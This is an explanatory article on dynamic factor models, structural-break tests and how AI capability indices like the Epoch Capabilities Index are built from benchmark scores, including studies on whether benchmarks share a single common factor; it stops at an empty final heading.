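# Dynamic factor models and tests for breaks in a common AI capability factor

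## What are a common factor and a structural break?

A dynamic factor model is a statistical model that explains the shared movement of many time series with one or a few unobserved variables, called common factors. It treats the remaining movement as specific to each series. Economists use these models to summarize hundreds of statistics on output, jobs and prices in a single measure of the business cycle. A structural break is a lasting change, at some date, in the parameters of the process that generates the data, such as a change in the average growth rate.

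People who track artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks, and scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research group, combines them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and analysts have asked whether that number began to grow faster at some date. A shift in what the benchmarks share looks like better evidence of a real change than a jump on one benchmark, which may have a cause specific to that benchmark. How much better depends on what a factor model can recover and what a break test can detect.

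### The model

Take three invented benchmarks, Algebra, Coding and Trivia, and suppose that someone records the best score on each once a quarter, in points above a starting level. The model with one factor is

x_it = λ_i f_t + e_it

Here x_it is the score on benchmark i in quarter t. The common factor, f_t, is unobserved and has one value per quarter, the same for all three benchmarks. The loading, λ_i, is how many points the score on benchmark i rises when the factor rises by one. The idiosyncratic component, e_it, is the part of the score that the factor does not explain, such as the effect of luck or of a batch of questions that happened to suit one model.

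| Quarter | Factor f_t (unobserved) | Algebra (λ = 2) | Coding (λ = 1) | Trivia (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.8 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

In quarter 4 the factor is 4, so the common part of the Algebra score is 2 × 4 = 8. The recorded score is 7.8 because Algebra's idiosyncratic component that quarter is −0.2. In practice, an analyst has only the three columns of scores and has to estimate the loadings and the factor from them.

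What makes the model dynamic is a second equation, in which the factor depends on its own past:

f_t = μ + φ f_(t−1) + η_t

The coefficient φ determines how much of last quarter's value persists, μ is a constant added each quarter, and η_t is a new shock. In the table, φ and μ are both 1 and the shocks are zero, so the factor rises by one each quarter.

The first equation is much older than the second. Barigozzi and Hallin (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, trace it to the psychometrician Charles Spearman, who in 1904 used a general mental ability to explain why people's results on different cognitive tests are correlated. His model had no time dimension. John Geweke added one in a 1977 paper, as did Sims and Sargent (1977) in *Business Cycle Modeling Without Pretending to Have Too Much A Priori Economic Theory*. Economists needed such a model because the obvious alternative, letting every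 series depend on last quarter's value of every other, requires too many parameters. Barigozzi and Hallin count 15,050 for 100 series.

Most early applications used only a handful of series. In the early 2000s, James Stock and Mark Watson, among others, showed how to extract factors from very large collections. In a later survey, *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics*, Stock and Watson (2016) fitted a single factor to 58 quarterly series on the US economy and compared it with four headline aggregates left out of the estimation. The factor accounted for 73% of the variation in annual GDP growth, after slow trends were removed, and 92% of the variation in employment growth.

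### Estimating the factor

Averaging the scores shows how the factor can be estimated. The mean of the three scores in a quarter equals the mean loading times the factor, plus the mean of the three idiosyncratic components. Positive and negative idiosyncratic components partly cancel, and they cancel more fully when there are more series. In quarter 1, dividing the mean score of 1.23 by the mean loading of 1.17 gives an estimate of 1.06 for the factor, whose true value is 1.

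The analyst does not know the loadings, though, and a plain average gives a series that responds weakly to the factor the same weight as one that responds strongly. Principal component analysis estimates the weights from the data. The analyst subtracts each series' mean, usually also divides by its standard deviation so that no series dominates merely because of its units, and computes how each pair of series varies together. The analyst then finds the weights, with their overall size held fixed, that make the weighted sum of the series vary as much as possible. That weighted sum at each date is the estimated factor, and the weights are proportional to the estimated loadings. For the table above, with scores left in points, the weights are in the ratio 2.01 : 1 : 0.49, close to the true 2 : 1 : 0.5.

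Least squares gives the same answer by choosing all the λ_i and f_t together to minimize the sum of squared differences between x_it and λ_i f_t. This version can handle missing scores because the sum can include only the scores that exist. Stock and Watson note that this requires assuming that whether a score is missing is unrelated to the factor.

Barigozzi and Hallin stress that principal components can be computed for any data, whereas a factor model rests on assumptions that may be false. In the toy data the first component captures 99.8% of the variance, but this is weak evidence for a common factor, because any three steadily rising lines would give a similar figure, whether or not they were linked. This is one reason econometricians remove trends first, usually by working with quarter-to-quarter changes, and the standard theory assumes they have done so. Removing the trend is awkward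 when studying AI progress, because the trend is what people want to know about.

A longer record also doesn't make up for having few series. With three benchmarks, extra quarters make the estimates of the loadings more precise, but the estimate of the factor in any one quarter still depends on three noisy scores. Averaging across series reduces this noise only if their idiosyncratic components are mostly unrelated. Two economic series from the same survey can share its errors, and two coding benchmarks with similar tasks could also have related errors.

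The dynamic equation helps somewhat here. A procedure called the Kalman filter combines each quarter's scores with a prediction based on the factor's past, so it smooths over time as well as across series. But the analyst has to specify how the factor moves, and a wrong specification distorts the result.

No method can recover the factor's units. Doubling every value of f_t and halving every loading leaves the products λ_i f_t unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well. The same is true of flipping the sign of both. Analysts therefore choose a convention, such as fixing the average squared loading at one or tying the factor to a named series so that one unit of the factor means one point on Algebra. The usual principal-components restrictions leave only the sign open, as *FARS* (2025), a paper on factor-model software, explains. With several factors, analysts can also mix the factors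 with one another and adjust the loadings to match. "The factor rose by two" is therefore meaningful only once the convention is stated, while "the factor now grows twice as fast as before" has the same meaning at any scale.

How many factors there are is partly a matter of judgment. One can plot how much each successive component adds to the variance explained and look for the point where the additions become small (a scree plot). Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed a formula in 2002. Let V(r) be the average squared error left over with r factors, N the number of series and T the number of dates. The analyst picks the r that minimizes

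ln V(r) + r × g, where commonly g = [(N + T) / (N × T)] × ln(min(N, T))

Adding a factor never makes the fit worse, so V(r) alone would always favor more factors, and g is the penalty for each one. With 40 series and 40 dates, g is 0.18, and an additional factor has to remove about 17% of the remaining squared error to be included. With 100 of each, it has to remove about 9%. The formula is guaranteed to find the right number of factors only as N and T both grow large, and it is useless with three benchmarks because three factors fit three series perfectly. Stock and Watson report that different methods frequently give different numbers of factors even on large data sets.

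### Where a break can occur

Any of the quantities in the two equations can change. The next table shows the scores in quarters 4, 5 and 6 after different changes at quarter 4, without noise and with quarters 1 to 3 unchanged.

| What changes | Algebra | Coding | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8, 10, 12 | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 2.5, 3 |
| Factor's level: up by 2 | 12, 14, 16 | 6, 7, 8 | 3, 3.5, 4 |
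| Factor's slope: 2 a quarter instead of 1 | 10, 14, 18 | 5, 7, 9 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 |
| Factor's variance: swings of +1, −2, +1 around the old trend | 10, 6, 14 | 5, 3, 7 | 2.5, 1.5, 3.5 |
| Algebra's loading: 3 instead of 2 | 12, 15, 18 | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 2.5, 3 |
| Algebra's idiosyncratic part: up by 4 | 12, 14, 16 | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 2.5, 3 |

The Algebra column is the same whether the factor's level shifts or only Algebra's idiosyncratic part does, so the Coding and Trivia columns are needed to tell a general advance from a quirk of one test. Stock and Watson (2009), in *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, reason in the same way about economic data. If a statistical office revises the survey behind one series, they expect that series' idiosyncratic part to behave differently and its loading perhaps to change, but they expect the factor's dynamics to stay the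 same. A benchmark whose answers had leaked into training data would be a natural counterpart.

The other columns do not always show whether the loadings or the factor changed. Suppose all three loadings rise by half. Algebra becomes 12, 15 and 18; Coding becomes 6, 7.5 and 9; and Trivia becomes 3, 3.75 and 4.5. The old loadings would produce the same numbers if the factor had gone to 6, 7.5 and 9, because the factor's scale is arbitrary. Bai, Duan and Han (2022), in *The likelihood ratio test for structural changes in factor models*, similarly note that a change in the factor's variance looks the same in the data as a change in the loadings, so tests designed for loadings commonly assume that the variance is constant.

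Level shifts and slope breaks also look different in quarterly changes, which analysts take to remove the trend. The level shift produces factor growth of 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, with a single spike that is easy to confuse with one large shock. The slope break produces 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, a lasting rise in average growth, which is what it means for progress to speed up.

### Testing for a break at an unknown date

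Suppose an estimated factor has grown over twelve quarters by 0.6, 1.4, 0.9, 1.2, 0.7, 1.1, 0.8, 1.5, 1.3, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.8. Growth looks faster towards the end. If the analyst had a date in mind beforehand, the classic test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, would compare average growth before and after it. For a break after quarter k out of n, one form of the statistic is

W(k) = (m₂ − m₁)² / [s² × (1/k + 1/(n − k))]

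where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages and s² is the variance of growth over the whole period. After quarter 7 average growth goes from 0.96 to 1.54, and W is 5.9. With a large sample and no break, W would exceed about 3.8 only 5% of the time. That 5% is the test's false-positive rate, how often it reports a break when there is none. By this standard the growth rate has changed.

But nobody chose quarter 7 beforehand; it stands out because the later numbers are high. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that even when the date is fixed in advance, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date. The remedy is to make the search part of the test by computing W at every admissible date and keeping the largest value. The admissible dates exclude roughly the first and last 15% of the sample, where one of the two averages would rest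 on too few observations. In the example, they run from quarter 2 to quarter 10, and the largest W is 5.9, at quarter 7.

The largest of many statistics tends to be big even when there is no break, so it needs a stricter threshold. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) tabulates the thresholds for large samples. For one parameter at the 5% level, with 15% of the sample left out at each end, the threshold is 8.68, compared with 3.79 when the midpoint is the only date tried. Letting two parameters change raises it to 11.72. The statistic of 5.9 is well below 8.68, so a rise of about 60% in average growth, which looks convincing on a chart, is compatible with no break. With twelve noisy observations, the test has little power, meaning that it would often miss a real break, so this result is not evidence of steady growth.

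According to Hansen's lectures, *Structural Breaks* (2012), these thresholds apply only if the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that they behave the same way throughout the sample. A test for a break in average growth meets this condition, but a line fitted to the factor's level needs different thresholds because its explanatory variable is time. The thresholds also produce too many false positives in small samples. For a forecasting equation of US GDP growth from 1960 to 2011, Hansen obtained a largest statistic of 27, which is significant at the 1% level by the standard table (p = 0.008). When he used the bootstrap, which simulates many data sets with no break, p rose to 0.106. A fall in the variance of GDP growth in the early 1980s was clearly significant by both methods. Boldea and Hall recommend the bootstrap in every case.

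Stock and Watson caution that break tests on factor models also react to parameters that drift gradually, so even a sound rejection does not establish a single abrupt break. Hansen notes that the test has low power against breaks close to the end of the sample, and recent changes are usually the ones of most interest in AI. In the twelve-quarter example, a change that began in the final quarter would not be among the candidate break dates.

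## How is one capability score built from many benchmarks?

A break test needs an estimated capability series, and for AI models, producing that series is much of the difficulty. In the invented example, every quarter had a score on all three benchmarks, and the scores had no upper limit. Real benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, and they often reach that limit within a year or two of a benchmark's release, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common.

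Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that a single number describes each model's capability, much as a rating describes a chess player. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, as chess puzzles do. A model's score on a benchmark then depends on the gap between the two numbers:

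score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores near 0% when its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and near 100% when its capability is far above. The slope α_b, called the benchmark's discrimination, sets how steeply the score rises with capability.

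### Fitting the equation

Ho and colleagues took their data from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Epoch ran some of the evaluations itself with consistent settings, and the rest came from outside sources whose setups varied. After dropping every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, they had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

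The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusts them all together to make the following sum as small as possible, in the form that Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives:

Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + [0.1 / (M + 2B − 2)] × (Σ C_m² + Σ D_b² + Σ α_b²)

M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. The second part, called regularization, is a small penalty on large values. It helps when, for example, every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, so almost any high difficulty would fit equally well. Even so, Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

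The −2 in the penalty accounts for two unknowns that are set by convention, the scale and the zero point. The scale is arbitrary, as in any factor model. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, a language-understanding test from 2019, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The equation therefore predicts that a model with capability 0 will score 50% on WinoGrande.

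### An example by hand

On this scale, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at its high setting at 2.65. Suppose there is also a harder benchmark, invented here, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2. The equation predicts these scores:

| Model | WinoGrande (D = 0, α = 1) | Harder benchmark (D = 2.5, α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (C = 1.77) | σ(1.77) = 85% | σ(−1.46) = 19% |
| GPT-5, high (C = 2.65) | σ(2.65) = 93% | σ(0.30) = 57% |

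The same gain in capability adds 8 points on WinoGrande and 38 on the harder test.

To estimate capability from a benchmark score s, the analyst solves the equation for C, which gives C = D + ln[s / (1 − s)] / α. Suppose a new model gets 80% on WinoGrande and 40% on the harder benchmark. WinoGrande alone implies a capability of 1.39, and the harder benchmark alone implies 2.30. With the benchmarks' parameters held fixed and the small penalty ignored, least squares gives 2.26, well above the midpoint of 1.84. WinoGrande's curve is almost flat at this level, so lowering C further would reduce the error there only slightly and would quickly increase the error on the harder benchmark.

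A model's score thus comes mostly from the benchmarks near its own level, and the estimate is imprecise when there are few of them. Benchmarks with steeper slopes also count for more, but over a narrower range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty on the current ECI scale but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model goes from an ECI of 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

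### The current version

Epoch has kept the equation but replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every parameter. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. Each benchmark now has its own noise level, and the noise shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. Epoch publishes the average of each model's range as that model's ECI, along with a 90% interval.

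The anchors have also changed. Epoch now scales and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with ECI scores for 264 models released since the start of 2023. Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw 40% becomes 20%. Epoch also corrects for known errors in the tests. The first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had an error rate of 43%, so the maximum score is taken to be 57%, and a raw 40% becomes 70%. If a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking effort, Epoch takes the highest. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure a model's best performance,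 but it gives models tested at many settings more chances of a lucky result.

### Single questions instead of averages

The ECI equation comes from item-response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Their two-parameter model applies the curve to one question at a time:

P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(a_j (θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the AI model's ability, b_j the question's difficulty and a_j its discrimination. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this statistical model to build a mathematics index from answers to individual questions on several benchmarks. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the fit minimizes cross-entropy, the sum of −ln of the probability predicted for each observed result. If the predicted chance of a correct answer was 90%, a correct answer adds 0.11 to the total and a wrong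 one adds 2.30.

Averaging scores across a benchmark's questions loses some of this information. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have difficulty 1 and half have difficulty 3, all with a discrimination of 2. A model with ability 2 would get 50%, and one with ability 2.5 would get 61%. If every question had difficulty 2, the stronger model would get 73%. A curve fitted to the mixed benchmark's average scores would have a lower slope, even though the questions separate strong models from weak ones just as sharply. The α_b in the ECI therefore partly reflects how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty.

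Averages can also mix different abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, is a question-level statistical model that allows for more than one ability. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found that a group of copyright questions in HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, had much less to do with safety than the rest. BenchMIRT predicted whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly with 79% accuracy, against 70% for a rule that assumes each model does as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. The plain average was slightly better, though, for ranking models on unseen questions. That is mildly reassuring for the ECI, which is meant more for comparing models than for explaining results on individual questions.

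Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmark results are available only in that form. As a result, the weight of a set of questions depends on how they are divided into benchmarks. MMLU has about 16,000 questions but only one score per model, so it contributes one squared error per model to the sum, the same as a benchmark with fifty questions. If MMLU were split into two halves of similar difficulty, it would contribute two. In the example above, splitting WinoGrande into two halves, each with a score of 80%, lowers the estimated capability from 2.26 to 2.21, although the model's answers are the same. A question-level fit would not change, because the questions would be the same. The current ECI counts ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 separately, as it does OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. There are good reasons to do so, but each such choice affects the index.

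### Principal components as an alternative

Principal components can also produce a capability score if the rows of the table are models instead of quarters. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of this kind by Greg Burnham, which used essentially the same data as theirs. His first component roughly matched their capability score. His second distinguished models that were strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics, and many of these were Claude models.

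Some algebra explains why the two methods can agree. Rearranging the ECI equation gives

ln[s / (1 − s)] = α_b C_m − α_b D_b

This is a linear factor model with a constant added, where the capability C_m is the factor and the slope α_b is the loading. Principal components analysis of scores transformed this way would estimate nearly the same thing as the ECI, although the transformation greatly magnifies small errors in scores near 0% or 100%.

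With raw percentages, the match is good only in the middle of the curve, where the score is approximately 1/2 + α_b (C_m − D_b) / 4. This straight line stays within five points of the curve between 20% and 80%, but it gives 124% when the true score is 95%. So the methods should agree when one factor dominates, most scores lie in the middle range and every benchmark covers the same models.

A linear method gives each benchmark a single loading, which is a problem when the data cover several generations of models. WinoGrande, for example, separates weak models well but hardly separates strong ones. One loading can't describe both facts, so its estimate will depend on which models are in the table. If the analyst added a year of new models, WinoGrande's loading would appear to fall even though the test had not changed. Empty cells are a further problem for principal components, because the basic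 form of the method requires a complete table.

### From scores to a time series

Time plays no part in any of this. Epoch AI uses only benchmark results and makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or computing power. If someone shuffled the release dates of all the models, every ECI score would stay the same. A history of AI progress appears only afterwards, when analysts plot the scores by date and, usually, keep just the models that beat everything released before them. Those record-setters form the frontier series. Epoch AI's data for late 2025 show how the rule works:

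| Release date | Model | ECI | 90% interval | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | none (anchor) | Yes |
| October 7 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 148.88 to 152.47 | Yes |
| November 13 | GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 148.55 to 150.84 | No |
| November 18 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 151.28 to 155.05 | Yes |
| November 24 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.97 | 148.00 to 152.68 | No |
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 153.04 to 157.24 | Yes |

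The series includes GPT-5 Pro because of a 0.29-point lead, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in its score. It excludes Claude Opus 4.5, even though that model's interval overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's. Picking the highest estimates also tends to favor models with positive errors, so the series probably slightly overstates capability.

The series is also short. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to June 2026, 18 models set an overall record, at very uneven intervals. The first record after GPT-4 came nearly a year later, when Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher. Break tests designed for regular quarterly data don't directly apply to such a series.

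Epoch AI therefore tried three other versions. In the first, it kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the second, it gave every day a value, carrying the current record forward until a model beat it. In the third, it also used daily values but drew a straight line from each record to the next, so that a period with many releases wouldn't look like faster progress just because it had more data points. Epoch also tracks records separately for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. GPT-4.5 counts as a record in the non-reasoning series at 137.63, although the reasoning model o1 had reached 142.67 two months earlier.

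Separate scores for each subject are less useful for studying trends. Epoch AI's mathematics and software scores take the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general ECI and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. Epoch AI warns that this forces every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. The Math ECI therefore could not show a lasting speed-up confined to mathematics.

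### What a dynamic factor model would change

The ECI has one capability per model instead of one factor value per date, and no equation linking it to the past. Several models can even share a date, as three versions of GPT-5.6 did on July 9, 2026, with scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. To make the ECI dynamic, an analyst would have to add something like

C_m = f_t + u_m and f_t = μ + f_(t−1) + η_t

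where f_t is the general state of AI when model m came out and u_m is how far that model stands from it. The second equation is the earlier one with φ set to 1, so μ is the usual growth per period. Requiring u_m to be zero or negative would make f_t the frontier.

The estimates would then draw on neighboring dates as well as benchmarks. Suppose past growth predicts a frontier score of 152, with a standard error of 2, and a new record-setting model's benchmark scores imply 156, also with a standard error of 2. The combined estimate is 154. If the new model has taken few suitable benchmarks and the standard error of its score is 4, the combined estimate falls to 152.8. Combining the two sources often improves the estimates when the series is noisy, and the uncertainty about the trend would include the uncertainty about individual scores.

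It is also a risk for someone looking for a break. If μ is constant, the fit pulls the first models after a real acceleration back towards the old trend, when they are the only evidence of a change. The analyst could let μ change, but would then have to specify how it changes, with very few records to learn from.

The ECI doesn't build a trend into the scores, so the fit did not impose the roughly straight-line rise in capabilities that Ho and colleagues found. The weakness is in the second step, when an analyst fits a trend to the scores as though they were exact measurements. Epoch's 2026 analysis, for instance, gave every score equal weight, however wide its uncertainty interval. The errors also aren't independent, because all the scores come from one joint fit, and a poor estimate of one benchmark's slope affects every model tested on it. Epoch AI notes that new data can slightly shift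 the scores of old models whose own results have not changed.

### Anthropic's and METR's indices

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the AECI, in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of those evaluations, describes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch's public data. According to *Epoch AI*, another page on the same site, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and took most of the models from Epoch's dataset. The basic method is therefore the same, and the main difference is the benchmarks.

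More benchmarks should make the scores more precise, but most were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its position was still uncertain. The link between the internal and public data is also weak. Comparing the difficulty of the two sets of tests requires models that have taken both kinds of test, or tests that appear in both collections. If there are few of these, a single unusual result can shift a whole group of models, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Outsiders can't refit the AECI without the internal results. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is by METR, an evaluation group with unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

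*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's own index, the MCI. The MCI draws on METR's evaluations of public models and focuses on abilities relevant to AI research and development, whereas the ECI gathers scores from many sources on subjects from chess to creative writing.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. Ho and colleagues built their capability scores without it, and the scores accounted for 85% of the variation in its logarithm. The current ECI includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, so any agreement between the two now partly reflects that overlap.

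The time horizon resembles an item-response model in which human working time fixes the difficulty of each task. METR's calculation assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore required much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving at a steady rate would have seemed to improve faster while their time horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range, and more slowly afterward.

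The ECI has a similar vulnerability. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it, but this depends on the choice of S-shaped curve. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, bend every benchmark's curve to match and still predict exactly the same scores. Stretching the scale unevenly in this way can create or remove a slope break, although changing its units cannot.

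## Do AI benchmarks really share a single factor?

Ho and colleagues assumed that one number can summarize each model's capability, which is reasonable only if different benchmarks rank models in much the same order. They largely do. Epoch AI compared benchmarks pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs across categories. Factor analysis estimates how many factors are needed to reproduce all the correlations at once.

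### How many factors researchers find

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores as of July 6, 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, counting one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two configurations. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance.

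Zhu used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, computes their components, and keeps a real component only if it explains more variance than 95% of its random counterparts. With each of the 12 benchmarks scaled to a variance of 1, the total variance was 12. The first component accounted for 9.53 of this, far above its threshold of 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only one factor.

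Zhu set several hypotheses and their passing thresholds in advance, and two failed. One was that four benchmarks of economically useful work, including GDPval, which tests professional tasks, would form a factor of their own. The other was that removing the effect of release date would shrink the first factor by at least 15 percentage points, but it shrank by 14.9.

A single factor left out some useful information. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors explained 81% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77% for a plain average. The advantage held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, so the evidence for more than one factor is modest.

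Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, got a similar result from 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Their scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so this is not really independent confirmation. They then ran three tests adapted from neuropsychology on up to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, but the score on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. That figure is very imprecise with so few models, but it raises the possibility that leaderboards look one-dimensional partly because of the tests they leave out.

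Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. As Zhu recounts, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors using 29 models and 27 tasks. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a method for evaluating AI models, lists the three as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling, and treats the two results as conflicting. Another group used a looser rule for keeping factors and found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The choice of rule also affected the result on Zhu's dataset, where a common alternative favored four factors instead of one.

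A small second factor can still be meaningful. In Greg Burnham's analysis of the ECI data for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights of similar size on the main benchmarks. The second component was only borderline significant in parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests in which models operate a computer or do office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham called it "Claudiness" and thought it reflected Anthropic's priorities.

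Burnham's estimate of "about half" is well below Zhu's 79.4%, perhaps because Burnham used more varied benchmarks. Even that estimate may be too high, because many scores were missing and he filled each gap using the five most similar models. This tends to reinforce whatever pattern the models already share.

Factor analysis doesn't find a dominant factor in every set of benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and reproduced the correlations badly. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well: strictness in refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, and what they call contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark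 that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. One version of parallel analysis kept only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

So the dominant factor in capability data isn't just a product of the method. But the contrast with safety benchmarks has a fairly mundane explanation. Nearly every capability score rises as models get larger and newer, whereas a developer who improves a model's score on one safety benchmark by making it refuse more often is likely to lower its score on another.

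### Size and release date

Suppose that skill at vision and skill at algebra have nothing to do with each other, but developers improve both every year. In a table of models from several years, the newer ones will be better at both. If release date accounts for four-fifths of the variance on every benchmark, and the remainder is unrelated, each pair of benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.8. When p benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

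[1 + (p − 1) × r] / p

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, the first principal component explains 82% of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found. Yet in this example, benchmark scores would be uncorrelated among models released on the same day. Parallel analysis can't detect this problem because the random tables it uses for comparison contain no trend. Zhu notes that strong positive correlations are as consistent with several capabilities improving together as with a single capability.

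The range of models tested affects how much benchmarks appear to share a single factor. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

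Model size can have the same effect as date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Using parallel analysis, Kearns kept five factors. The largest accounted for 72% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it (R² = 0.47). Kearns called the general factor "illusory" and concluded that it is a proxy for size.

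Kearns's numbers support a weaker claim. When he subtracted the part of each score that model size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance explained by the first component fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19. That component still explained about half the remaining variance. Some of that could reflect differences in training data and computing power, which parameter counts miss, but Kearns did not show that it does.

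In Zhu's preferred statistical model, which controls for size and converts scores to log-odds, the largest factor accounts for only 41% of the shared variance, down from 72%. The control for size doesn't explain the drop, because the same conversion without the size term also gave 41%. Zhu at first attributed the drop to the control for size, and used the drop to set the 15-point threshold for release dates.

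*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used the same leaderboard as Kearns but analyzed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. A general factor plus one specific factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. The general factor rose strongly with model size, while most of the specific factors hardly rose. The main exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. Hardy and colleagues also warn that many of the leaderboard's roughly 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models, so it holds much less independent information than its size suggests.

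### Spurious factors in trending data

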